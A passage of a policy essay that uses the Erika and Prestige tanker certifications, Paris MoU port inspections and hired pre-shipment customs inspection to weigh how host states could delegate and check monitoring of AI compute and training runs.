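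The trouble was in two ballast tanks near the middle of the ship, which held seawater when the ship needed weight. In April 1997 the French society Bureau Veritas, which certified the ship at the time, found the tanks in unacceptable condition, with parts of the steel up to 19 percent thinner than when new. The ship's manager then asked RINA, an Italian society, whether it would certify the ship instead. In February 1998 RINA's surveyor spent two days aboard and found places where the deck had lost between 18 and 68 percent of its thickness. He judged the ship unacceptable without major repairs.

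Bureau Veritas's certificate ran out in June 1998, when the ship was due for its five-yearly survey, the most thorough kind. After a short extension, the owner switched to RINA. A RINA-approved contractor measured the steel at about 7,000 points while the ship was in a repair yard in Montenegro. After the repairs, RINA gave the ship its highest class. CPEM considered 7,000 measurements too few for a ship of that size and noted that RINA's surveyor had not been present for all of the repairs.

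In late November 1999, a RINA surveyor in Sicily saw further corrosion on the Erika. He asked for new measurements by January 2000 and left the ship's class valid until the end of that month. On 12 December the ship broke in two off Brittany with nearly 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. Helicopters rescued all 26 crew members. Cedre, a French centre that studies water pollution, estimates that between 19,000 and 20,000 tonnes spilled.

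RINA blamed several parties for the loss. According to MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*, its own investigation concluded that an initial crack low in the hull had grown because people misjudged and mishandled it. CPEM did criticise the captain and the manager for not following the emergency plan. But according to ITIC's *Erika*, experts appointed by the French courts called the collapse the inevitable result of corrosion in the ballast tanks and said RINA should have been able to detect that corrosion in 1999.

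Other inspectors had many chances to notice it. Port authorities inspected the ship eight times between April 1996 and November 1999 and detained it twice. In May 1998 Norwegian inspectors noted corrosion of the hull and asked for a priority inspection at a later port. A year later, inspectors in Sardinia checked only the certificates, found nothing wrong and cancelled the priority. Oil companies inspected the ship seven times in its last 13 months. But none of these inspectors examined the ballast tanks, because the ship was usually loading or unloading when they came aboard. They relied on the certifier's papers or what the captain told them.

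In August 1999, after another of the manager's ships had been detained, Malta asked RINA to audit the company again. RINA found serious failings in its safety management and on 23 August recommended that Malta suspend the company's safety certificate, which RINA had no power to do itself. Malta did not follow the recommendation, and CPEM thought that events might have turned out differently if it had. The manager gave up the certificate voluntarily after the Erika sank.

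In this case the delegate reported honestly and the state did nothing. A host state could guard against this by writing the consequence of an adverse report into the data centre's licence. For example, the licence could lapse 14 days after the report unless a named official gave written reasons for keeping it in force. The operator would then no longer benefit if the state did nothing.

### The Prestige

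The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) certified the tanker Prestige, which was a year younger than the Erika and flew the flag of the Bahamas. In April and May 2001, two ABS surveyors examined the ship in Guangzhou for its five-yearly survey and found corrosion. The shipyard replaced 363 tonnes of steel, according to Professional Mariner's *In the aftermath of Prestige*, but did not replace the side plates, based on thickness measurements. ABS carried out an annual survey in Dubai in May 2002.

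In November 2002 the tanker Prestige, carrying about 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, cracked open on its starboard side in a storm off north-western Spain. Spain refused to let it take shelter, and tugs towed it out to sea, where it broke apart six days after the crack opened.

ABS said the *Prestige* had complied with all its rules. According to MarineLink, ABS's analysis suggested that the ship might have been damaged after its last survey, while transferring oil to or from other vessels in St Petersburg. ABS admitted it had no evidence of such damage, but considered it more likely to have contributed than any other factor. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Prestige Report* also looked at other possible weaknesses, including fatigue, corrosion and the new steel fitted during earlier repairs. The case against ABS is therefore weaker than the case against the certifier in the *Erika* disaster.

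At ABS's request, the International Association of Classification Societies audited its surveys of the ship. The auditors were ABS's competitors and shared its interest in the trade's reputation, though observers from the IMO, the European Union and the Bahamas accompanied them. Port inspectors had found nothing alarming either. The Motorship's *Timeline to disaster* reports five port inspections since 1998, which found four minor deficiencies and led to no detentions.

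### Who can be sued

French courts held RINA responsible for the Erika's pollution but never tried Malta. They convicted RINA along with Total, the oil company that had chartered the ship, and the heads of the companies that owned and managed it. An appeal court upheld the convictions in 2010, and the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, upheld them in 2012. An international convention protects several parties to an oil shipment by directing claims to the shipowner, but according to Blank Rome's *Erika Process*, the appeal court ruled that it does not protect a classification society. The court also found that RINA had issued certificates several times without first inspecting the ship. Damages in the case totalled 203.8 million euros, according to the IOPC Funds (2019), which compensate victims of tanker spills.

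French investigators had also brought proceedings against Malta's maritime authority, but the Paris appeal court dropped them in June 2004 because the authority was part of the Maltese state and therefore immune (*French Appeals Court Drops Proceedings*, 2004). The private firm was liable, but the authority that had guaranteed the survey under the treaty was not. France could still have brought a state-to-state claim against Malta, but individual victims could not.

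Certifiers have since argued that they share the immunity of the states they work for. According to the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, an appeal court in Bordeaux rejected this defence in 2017 when France sued ABS over the Prestige, but only for ABS's work in classing the ship. France's highest civil court dismissed ABS's appeal (Cour de cassation, 2019). Spain's suit against ABS in New York failed in 2012 because an American appeal court found too little evidence that ABS had been reckless.

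In 2006, the Al Salam Boccaccio 98, a ferry that RINA had certified for Panama, its flag state, sank in the Red Sea, killing more than 1,000 people. Agence Europe's *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel* reports that the European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that survivors and victims' families could sue RINA in Italy. In the court's view, checking a ship against existing rules did not amount to using a state's public powers.

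These cases leave some doubt about when a private delegate is immune. A host state could remove that doubt by contract, requiring its cloud provider or auditor to waive any immunity and accept liability for negligent reports. One of the American draft bills would instead shield AI auditors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. One reason to limit liability is that damages on the scale of the Erika's would ruin a nonprofit evaluator with a few dozen employees. A cap on damages, backed by compulsory insurance, might keep auditors in business and still make them careful.

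### Recognition, fines and switching

After the Erika sank, the European Union tightened its control of classification societies. A society now needs recognition under a 2009 EU regulation before a member state may authorise it to survey ships. The European Commission assesses each recognised society at least every two years, with the help of inspectors from the European Maritime Safety Agency. The Commission can fine a society up to 5 percent of its average annual turnover from work covered by the regulation, or withdraw its recognition.

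Joint inspection of classification societies spares small states much of the expense of supervision. Malta, for example, benefits from EU inspections it would struggle to organise by itself. Southeast Asian states could likewise accredit AI auditors jointly and share a small team to inspect them.

Withdrawing recognition from a classification society is drastic because a few societies do most of the certification. If the EU withdrew it from one of the six largest, thousands of ships would need new certificates, and the remaining societies would have to find surveyors for them. RINA is still among those six despite its conviction in the Erika case. Fines are easier to use because the society can pay them and keep working. The problem would be worse with AI auditors, since withdrawing accreditation from one of two qualified firms would leave only one.

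The EU withdrew recognition from the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. From 2023 to 2025, Paris MoU port inspectors checked ships with the register's certificates 146 times and did not hold it responsible for any detention. A host state that relies on foreign accreditation should expect that an auditor may lose its accreditation because of foreign policy, however good its work.

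EU law also makes it harder to change societies to escape repairs. The old society must tell the new one about overdue surveys and repairs, and the new one can't issue certificates until the owner has completed them. The societies already had a transfer agreement when the Erika moved to RINA, and RINA knew from its own surveyor how bad the ship's condition was, so better information alone would probably not have prevented the sinking. A similar rule for AI would require an outgoing auditor to give its successor any unresolved findings, and would bar the successor from signing a clean report until the developer had dealt with them.

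### Inspecting foreign ships in port

European states already inspected foreign ships in port before the Erika sank, but they later strengthened the system, for example by banning more of the ships they repeatedly detained. In 2025, the Paris MoU's inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections and found deficiencies in 9,879 of them. They detained ships in 688 inspections, or 4.18 percent, compared with 3.86 percent in 2023. They also banned 19 ships from the region's ports, up from 11 in 2023.

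The Paris MoU publishes these results for each flag and certifier over three years. It sets a limit for each flag based on a detention rate of 7 percent plus a margin for chance, and flags that exceed their limit go on the black list. Inspectors checked ships flagged in Cameroon 138 times between 2023 and 2025. A 7 percent rate would mean about ten detentions, and the margin raised the limit to 15, but Cameroon had 44. Norway had 23 detentions in 1,742 inspections and is near the top of the white list. The latest lists contain 40 white, 19 grey and ten black flags.

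For certifiers, the yardstick is 2 percent, and only detentions for which inspectors hold the certifier responsible count.

| Certifier | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions attributed to the certifier | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNV (Norway) | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% |
| Bureau Veritas (France) | 12,261 | 31 | 0.25% |
| Lloyd's Register (Britain) | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (Japan) | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% |
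| RINA (Italy) | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% |
| ABS (United States) | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping (Greece) | 106 | 6 | 5.7% |

Hansa's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained* explains that these ratings help determine each ship's risk profile, which sets how often inspectors board it. A low-risk ship can go two or three years without an inspection, while a high-risk ship may face one every five or six months. To count as low-risk, a ship must also fly a white-listed flag whose state has undergone an IMO audit. Owners therefore have a reason to pay for a strict certifier and a respectable flag, which counters the usual temptation to choose a lenient certifier.

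Raw detention rates overstate how much the flag and certifier matter, because they also reflect the kinds of ships inspected. In 2025 inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8 percent of inspections and container ships in 2.0 percent. A society that mostly certifies old cargo ships would therefore have a higher detention rate than one that certifies new container ships, even if both were equally careful. The shipping researchers Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff tried to separate these influences in a 2009 analysis of about 26,500 inspections in the Indian Ocean region. They found that the ship's age contributed most to differences in detention, followed by the certifier.

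The data came from a single region and covered detentions rather than sinkings. Detentions are an imperfect measure of danger, because port inspectors who expect problems with a certifier's ships will look harder and find more. Dangerous ships can also pass inspection. The Prestige was not detained in any of its last five inspections before it sank.

Port inspectors still see little of a ship's internal structure. Risk4Sea's *PSC Guidelines for Detailed Ships' Inspection* tells them to base their assessment of a tanker's structure on the survey report file, which consists largely of the certifier's own work. They can notice that a file is missing or that it contradicts visible rust on deck. But if a surveyor has invented a thickness reading for steel deep inside a tank, the port inspector will probably believe it.

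Some ships avoid inspection entirely. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at any port. Maritime Review reports that the IMO's legal committee counted 529 ships falsely flying a country's flag within a year.

### What could replace the port

A data centre never leaves its host state, so foreign inspectors cannot detain it. If Malaysia accepted poor reports from its delegate, Indonesia could complain but would have no right to enter the data centre. An outside check would have to rely on something that crosses the border or on the host state's consent.

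Finished models cross borders, so the countries where developers sell them could check them somewhat as ports inspect ships. A regulator could ask which data centre trained a model, how many chip-hours the run took and who had verified the figures. It could refuse entry if the developer had no answer or had used an auditor with a poor record. This would give developers a reason to avoid host states with weak monitoring. Certification of whole jurisdictions would work similarly, but through trade in general. Checks on models entering a market would miss a model that a company or army kept for its own use, just as port inspectors miss a ship that never enters port.

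Chips cross borders to reach data centres, whereas ships themselves travel to foreign ports. A data centre needs new chips every few years to stay competitive, and the American rule of November 2026 already requires sellers to ask for customer records before delivery. Refusing to supply more chips is the closest equivalent to banning a ship. But an operator can keep using its existing chips for years, and the seller's government decides which questions sellers must ask.

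Neighbouring host states could also agree to inspect one another's data centres, the arrangement closest to the Paris MoU. Singaporean engineers might count chips and compare invoices in Johor, while Malaysian engineers did the same in Singapore. The two countries compete for investment, so their inspectors would have little reason to overlook lax monitoring in the other country, unless the governments quietly agreed to be lenient. If the participating states published a record for each delegate, each state could learn from the others' inspections.

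Such a record would take a long time to become useful. Suppose a group of states had 40 large data centres, three auditors shared them equally, and inspectors visited each site once a year. After three years, each auditor's sites would have had about 40 inspections in total. The Paris MoU doesn't rate a certifier with fewer than 60 inspections. If an auditor had wrongly approved one site in ten, 20 inspections of randomly chosen sites would have a 12 percent chance of missing all its mistakes. The states would have to investigate individual failures closely, as France did with the Erika, instead of waiting for enough inspections to judge the auditors statistically.

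The host state would also have to let the foreign inspectors read its sealed power recorders, because a finished training run, unlike corrosion in a ship's tank, leaves no visible trace.

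## Customs inspection by hired foreign companies

From the mid-1980s, governments that could not rely on their own customs officers hired foreign companies to check imports. The government usually paid these companies, whereas factories in Gujarat paid their own auditors and shipowners pay the societies that certify their ships. Economists have since measured what the governments got for their money.

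Governments in developing countries stood to lose a lot from customs fraud, because import duties supplied an average of 23 percent of their central government revenue in 1990. An importer who owes a 20 percent duty on goods worth $100,000 can save $10,000 by declaring them at $50,000, and can share the savings with the officer who accepts the false figure. Economists call this under-invoicing.

### How the inspections worked

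Under pre-shipment inspection, the importer told the inspection company's local office about a coming shipment. The company sent an agent in the exporting country to examine the goods at the seller's premises or the port of departure. The agent checked the quantity, the value and the tariff category, which determines the rate of duty. According to USITC, the American government's trade commission, the company judged the price by working out the range of prices in the export market and comparing the invoice with it. In many programmes the agent also sealed the container.

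The company sent its assessment to the client government, but customs officers in the importing country still collected the duty. The finance ministry could later compare the duty implied by the company's report with the duty collected. A clerk could do this from two lists, without knowing anything about textiles or machine parts.

The Geneva company SGS started the first such programme for Indonesia in 1985. Three other firms won many of the later contracts: Cotecna, also of Geneva, Inchcape Testing Services of London, and Bureau Veritas of Paris, which certified the Erika before RINA did. Thirteen countries had programmes in 1990 and 34 in 1995, and 50 had tried one by the end of 2000. The usual fee was about 1 percent of the value of the goods inspected, with a minimum of around $250 per shipment. In the 1990s the companies earned roughly $500 million a year from this work, and the fees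 averaged 1.3 percent of the tax revenue of the countries that used them.

### What the state got for its fee

*Integrity for Hire* (Yang, 2008) uses import duty figures from 104 developing countries between 1980 and 2000, including 19 with figures from before and after inspections began. It measures how each country's duties changed when inspections started, allowing for the country's own long-term trend and for changes that affected all countries in the same year. Comparing countries that hired inspectors with countries that did not would have been misleading, because the former were poorer and had more corrupt officials to begin with.

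Revenue from duties rose by 15 to 30 percent in the first five years of inspections. Yang found that revenue from other taxes and average tariff rates hardly changed when inspections began, which suggests that the increase did not come from broader tax reforms made at the same time. The increase also appeared when he compared revenue only within periods when the same national leader, finance minister and head of customs were in office. A reform confined to the customs service could still account for part of it.

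Yang also found signs of less fraud. He compared the imports each country recorded with the exports its trading partners reported sending there. The share of those exports recorded as imports rose by about 7 percent in the first five years, but the improvement did not last. Duties were more than 50 percent higher from the sixth year on, but Yang treats that figure as speculative because other taxes began to rise around the ninth year.

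His cost-benefit calculation assumes a country that imports goods worth 100. Inspecting 90 percent of them at a fee of 1 percent costs 0.90. Duties start at 15.25, the average for the 19 countries. Inspection raises them by 15 percent, his lowest estimate, to 17.54. The government collects 2.29 more, about 2.6 times the fee. The calculation leaves out any cost of delays to traders.

Duty revenue had to rise by only about 6 percent to cover the fee, but the return depends on high tariffs. If duties were 5 percent of the value of imports, a 15 percent increase in revenue would bring in 0.75 percent of that value, less than the fee. A country that cut its tariffs could start losing money on a contract that had been profitable.

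### Evasion that moved

The Philippines started inspections in 1987. For several years they covered only goods from certain countries. By the end of 1989 there were nine, including Japan, Singapore and Taiwan. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split large ones to avoid inspection. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November.

*Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) compares imports from the countries where inspections applied with imports from all other countries. Relative to the comparison group, the share of imports arriving in shipments worth between $500 and $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points, but the share going to export processing zones rose by 2.7 points. Licensed factories in these zones could import materials duty-free, and inspectors did not check goods sent there. Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance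 had stayed the same. Some of the shift may have been legal, if factories moved into the zones.

Yang estimates that the government lost $36.8 million on the change. Over 15 months, it gained $24.6 million in extra duties and saved inspection fees, but it paid $28 million for the additional inspections and lost $33.3 million in duties on goods that moved to the zones. Inspecting a small shipment could also cost more than the duty on it. At the average tariff of 17.8 percent, the duty on a $1,000 shipment was $178, but the inspection company charged at least $225.

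Yang's model of smuggling explains who switches to another route. If an importer owes D in duty and evades a share s of it, the profit is

D × s − c × s² − F

where c measures how fast the risks and costs grow as the importer smuggles more, and F is the fixed cost of setting up the method. The importer does best by evading a share of D ÷ 2c, which gives a profit of D² ÷ 4c − F.

Suppose splitting shipments has no fixed cost, and a crackdown raises its c from $100,000 to $400,000. Using a processing zone has a c of $100,000 and a fixed cost of $15,000.

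| Duty owed | Profit from splitting, before | Profit from splitting, after | Profit from using a zone | Result of the crackdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $25,000 | $6,250 | $10,000 | The importer switches and still evades half the duty |
| $40,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | A loss of $11,000 | The importer keeps splitting but evades 5 percent instead of 20 |

The crackdown reduces evasion by the smaller importer but doesn't change how much the larger one evades. Yang's data fit this pattern, since more goods moved to the zones when their product group had higher tariffs or larger import volumes.

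AI developers would face a similar choice if a host state made large cloud providers report their large customers but exempted companies that own their clusters. A start-up renting a few hundred chips would probably accept the reporting. A frontier developer, which has the most to gain from avoiding it, could afford to build its own data centre. If it did, the state would have better records on start-ups than on the developers it most needs to monitor.

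### Why the results differed

*Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* (Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, 2006) found that inspection reduced under-invoicing in the Philippines but increased it in Argentina and Indonesia. The Indonesian result is fragile, because a 2003 version of the paper found no significant effect there.

Their finding on the Philippines can be reconciled with Yang's. If importers stop declaring false prices and send the goods through a duty-free zone instead, under-invoicing falls but the government still doesn't receive the duty. The Philippine government also extended inspection to imports from all countries in March 1992, which left importers fewer ways to avoid inspection.

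Anson and colleagues show in a theoretical model that inspection can either reduce or increase fraud, because it changes both the information available and the incentives for importers and customs officers to collude. Fraud may increase if officers check less carefully once a company is checking for them, because nobody then catches the company's mistakes.

The most important difference between countries was probably whether anyone used the inspectors' reports. Customs officers could ignore them, and officers who took bribes had a reason to. Their superiors could catch this only by comparing the reports with the duties collected, and Yang notes that some superiors might lack the skill to do this or be corrupt themselves. Some governments may have hired inspectors mainly to satisfy international lenders.

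*Committing to Civil Service Reform*, a World Bank study, concludes that inspection is "more of a fiscal burden than a panacea" if a government tries nothing else. It works best where the customs service already performs fairly well, because it makes evaders easier to catch. This is consistent with Yang's average, which a few countries that used the reports well could have raised for the whole group. But it weakens the case for delegating when a state has no capacity of its own. A host state could pay for excellent reports on AI training and gain nothing from them, as Malta did with RINA's warning about the Erika's manager.

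Customs ministries needed only modest skill, however. Matching reports with receipts is bookkeeping, and so is matching a provider's customer list with chip deliveries. A host state should be able to find people who can do this even if it can't hire AI engineers, but finding an official willing to act on a mismatch is harder.

### The contracts in Pakistan

An inspector paid by the state has less reason to please importers, but it has a reason to please whoever awards the contract. Pakistan ran inspection programmes from April 1990 to November 1991 and from September 1994 to November 1997. Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto's government gave the second round of contracts to SGS and Cotecna. After she lost office in 1996, investigators alleged that the companies had agreed to pay commissions to offshore firms linked to her husband, Asif Ali Zardari, and her family. The couple denied wrongdoing,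 and the case went through courts in two countries.

| Date | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Lahore High Court | Convicted both of corruption, with five years in prison and a fine of $8.6 million |
| April 2001 | Supreme Court of Pakistan | Set aside the convictions because of judicial bias and ordered a new trial |
| 2003 | Investigating magistrate in Geneva | Found both guilty of money laundering, with suspended six-month sentences; they contested the ruling, so it never became final |
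| August 2008 | Geneva's chief prosecutor | Closed the case after Pakistan's government had withdrawn from it |
| November 2015 | Accountability court in Islamabad | Acquitted Zardari; an assassin had killed Bhutto in 2007 |

No conviction of Bhutto or Zardari stands. In 2012 the Supreme Court convicted Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani of contempt for refusing to ask Switzerland to reopen the case, and he lost his office.

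Ending the contract also led SGS to bring an international arbitration claim against Pakistan, which the two sides settled in 2004. SGS brought another claim against the Philippines over unpaid fees of about 200 million Swiss francs, which was also settled. A host state that hires a foreign auditor should therefore specify in the contract how either side can end it and which court will hear disputes.

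These proceedings did not establish whether the inspections were honest. An inspector can win a contract corruptly and still value the goods correctly. But a minister who has taken money from the inspector will be reluctant to question its reports or replace it. Open bidding and published fees would make such payments harder to hide. Several host states could also choose an AI auditor jointly, so that bribing one minister would not be enough to win the contract.

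### How trade rules ended most of it

Exporters disliked the inspections because they added delay and expense, and because an inspection company could reject an exporter's prices. USITC noted that this could happen even without evidence that the exporter had done anything wrong. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, included an agreement on pre-shipment inspection. As Rome describes in *The Background Requirements and Future of the GATT WTO Preshipment Inspection Agreement*, the agreement requires governments and their inspectors to treat exporters equally, publish their procedures and keep business information confidential. It also set up an independent body to settle disputes between exporters and inspection companies.

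The later Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, went much further. It forbids members to require pre-shipment inspection for tariff classification or customs valuation, the two tasks for which most client governments had hired the companies. For other kinds of inspection, it only encourages members not to introduce new requirements (WTO, *Measure 10.5*). The reasoning is that compulsory inspections can be an unnecessary and costly barrier to trade (International Trade Centre, *Pre-shipment inspection*).

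The practice continues. Developing countries could choose later dates for applying parts of the agreement, and inspections for other purposes remain legal. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Customs Valuation Committee Discusses Preshipment Inspection Issues* reports that Cambodia and Pakistan presented their current arrangements to WTO members in April 2026, and that several members wanted governments to update what they had told the WTO about such programmes.

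The 2017 agreement would probably also discourage a host state from requiring a foreign company to count and test AI chips before they leave the exporting country. Counting the chips after they arrive would avoid this problem.

### What remained when the inspectors left

Critics also argued that hired inspectors kept governments from building proper customs services. A finance minister who regularly receives reliable valuations from a company in Geneva has little reason to spend years training valuation officers, and the officers have little chance to practise. Rome points out that the 1995 agreement did not guarantee that countries would move from hired inspection to more conventional methods.

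Of the 19 countries Yang followed from before their inspection programmes began, seven had started by the end of 1990. Four of those seven, Bolivia, Cameroon, Madagascar and Sierra Leone, still had programmes ten years later. That could mean that they had become dependent on the programmes, or that the programmes were worth the money.

Yang's data allow a rough test of whether the gains lasted. While a programme was new, duties were 15 to 30 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, but after it ended they were about 1 percent higher. Taken at face value, the gains disappeared when the inspectors left, though the country was no worse off than before it hired them. However, the estimate is very imprecise because few programmes had ended by 2000, and most of those had ended recently. The true figure after a programme ended could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter lower to almost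 40 percent higher.

The Philippines ended its programme in March 2000, after 13 years. *Minimizing Smuggling and Restoring Public Trust in the Philippine Bureau of Customs* (Abante, 2019) proposed a ten-point reform agenda for the service. Abante, who had worked on a customs reform team from 2013 to 2016, argued that better risk management would not last without wider reform of the organisation. So the service still had serious problems more than a decade after the inspectors left. Nobody knows whether it would have been stronger if the government had spent the fees on its own officers.

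Outside inspection can also help a state build capacity. Yang suggests that duties may have risen further in later years because governments needed time to set up information systems, appoint honest enforcers and learn how to use the reports. Whether a host state learns from its AI auditors probably depends on the contract. The contract could require the auditor to take two local engineers on every visit, hand over its working papers and train a team to take over the chip counts within five years. An auditor that hopes to renew its contract would have little reason to offer this unless asked.

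### Finding a yardstick for AI

Customs inspectors and AI monitors differ in whose interests they might serve. The Swiss government had little stake in what duty a Philippine importer paid, but the US government has a large stake in who trains AI models. The fee would be manageable in either case. A one-off charge of 1 percent on the chips in a data centre with 20,000 H100s, at the price mentioned earlier, would raise about $6 million, enough for ten assessments the size of Apollo's at OpenAI.

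The biggest difference is that a finance minister could judge the inspectors by customs revenue. If duties had not risen after two years, the minister could ask why and cancel the contract. A government that pays companies to monitor AI training has no such figure, because a good monitor and a useless one may both report no undeclared runs.

A host state could create a yardstick by taxing compute. A levy of one cent for every hour that a chip is rented or used would raise about $1.75 million a year from 20,000 chips running continuously. The provider's usage report would become a tax return, so the tax authority would have a reason to check it against electricity bills and customers' accounts, even if it knew nothing about AI. But providers would save money by under-reporting, as importers did. A levy this small would give them little reason to do so, though the tax authority would also have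 little reason to check carefully.

The state could also test a cloud provider by having a public university rent enough chips to pass the reporting threshold, without telling the provider why, and then checking whether the rental appears in the next report. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 chips for a week would cost $336,000. The test would show whether the provider reports an ordinary customer, but not whether it would report its own AI team.
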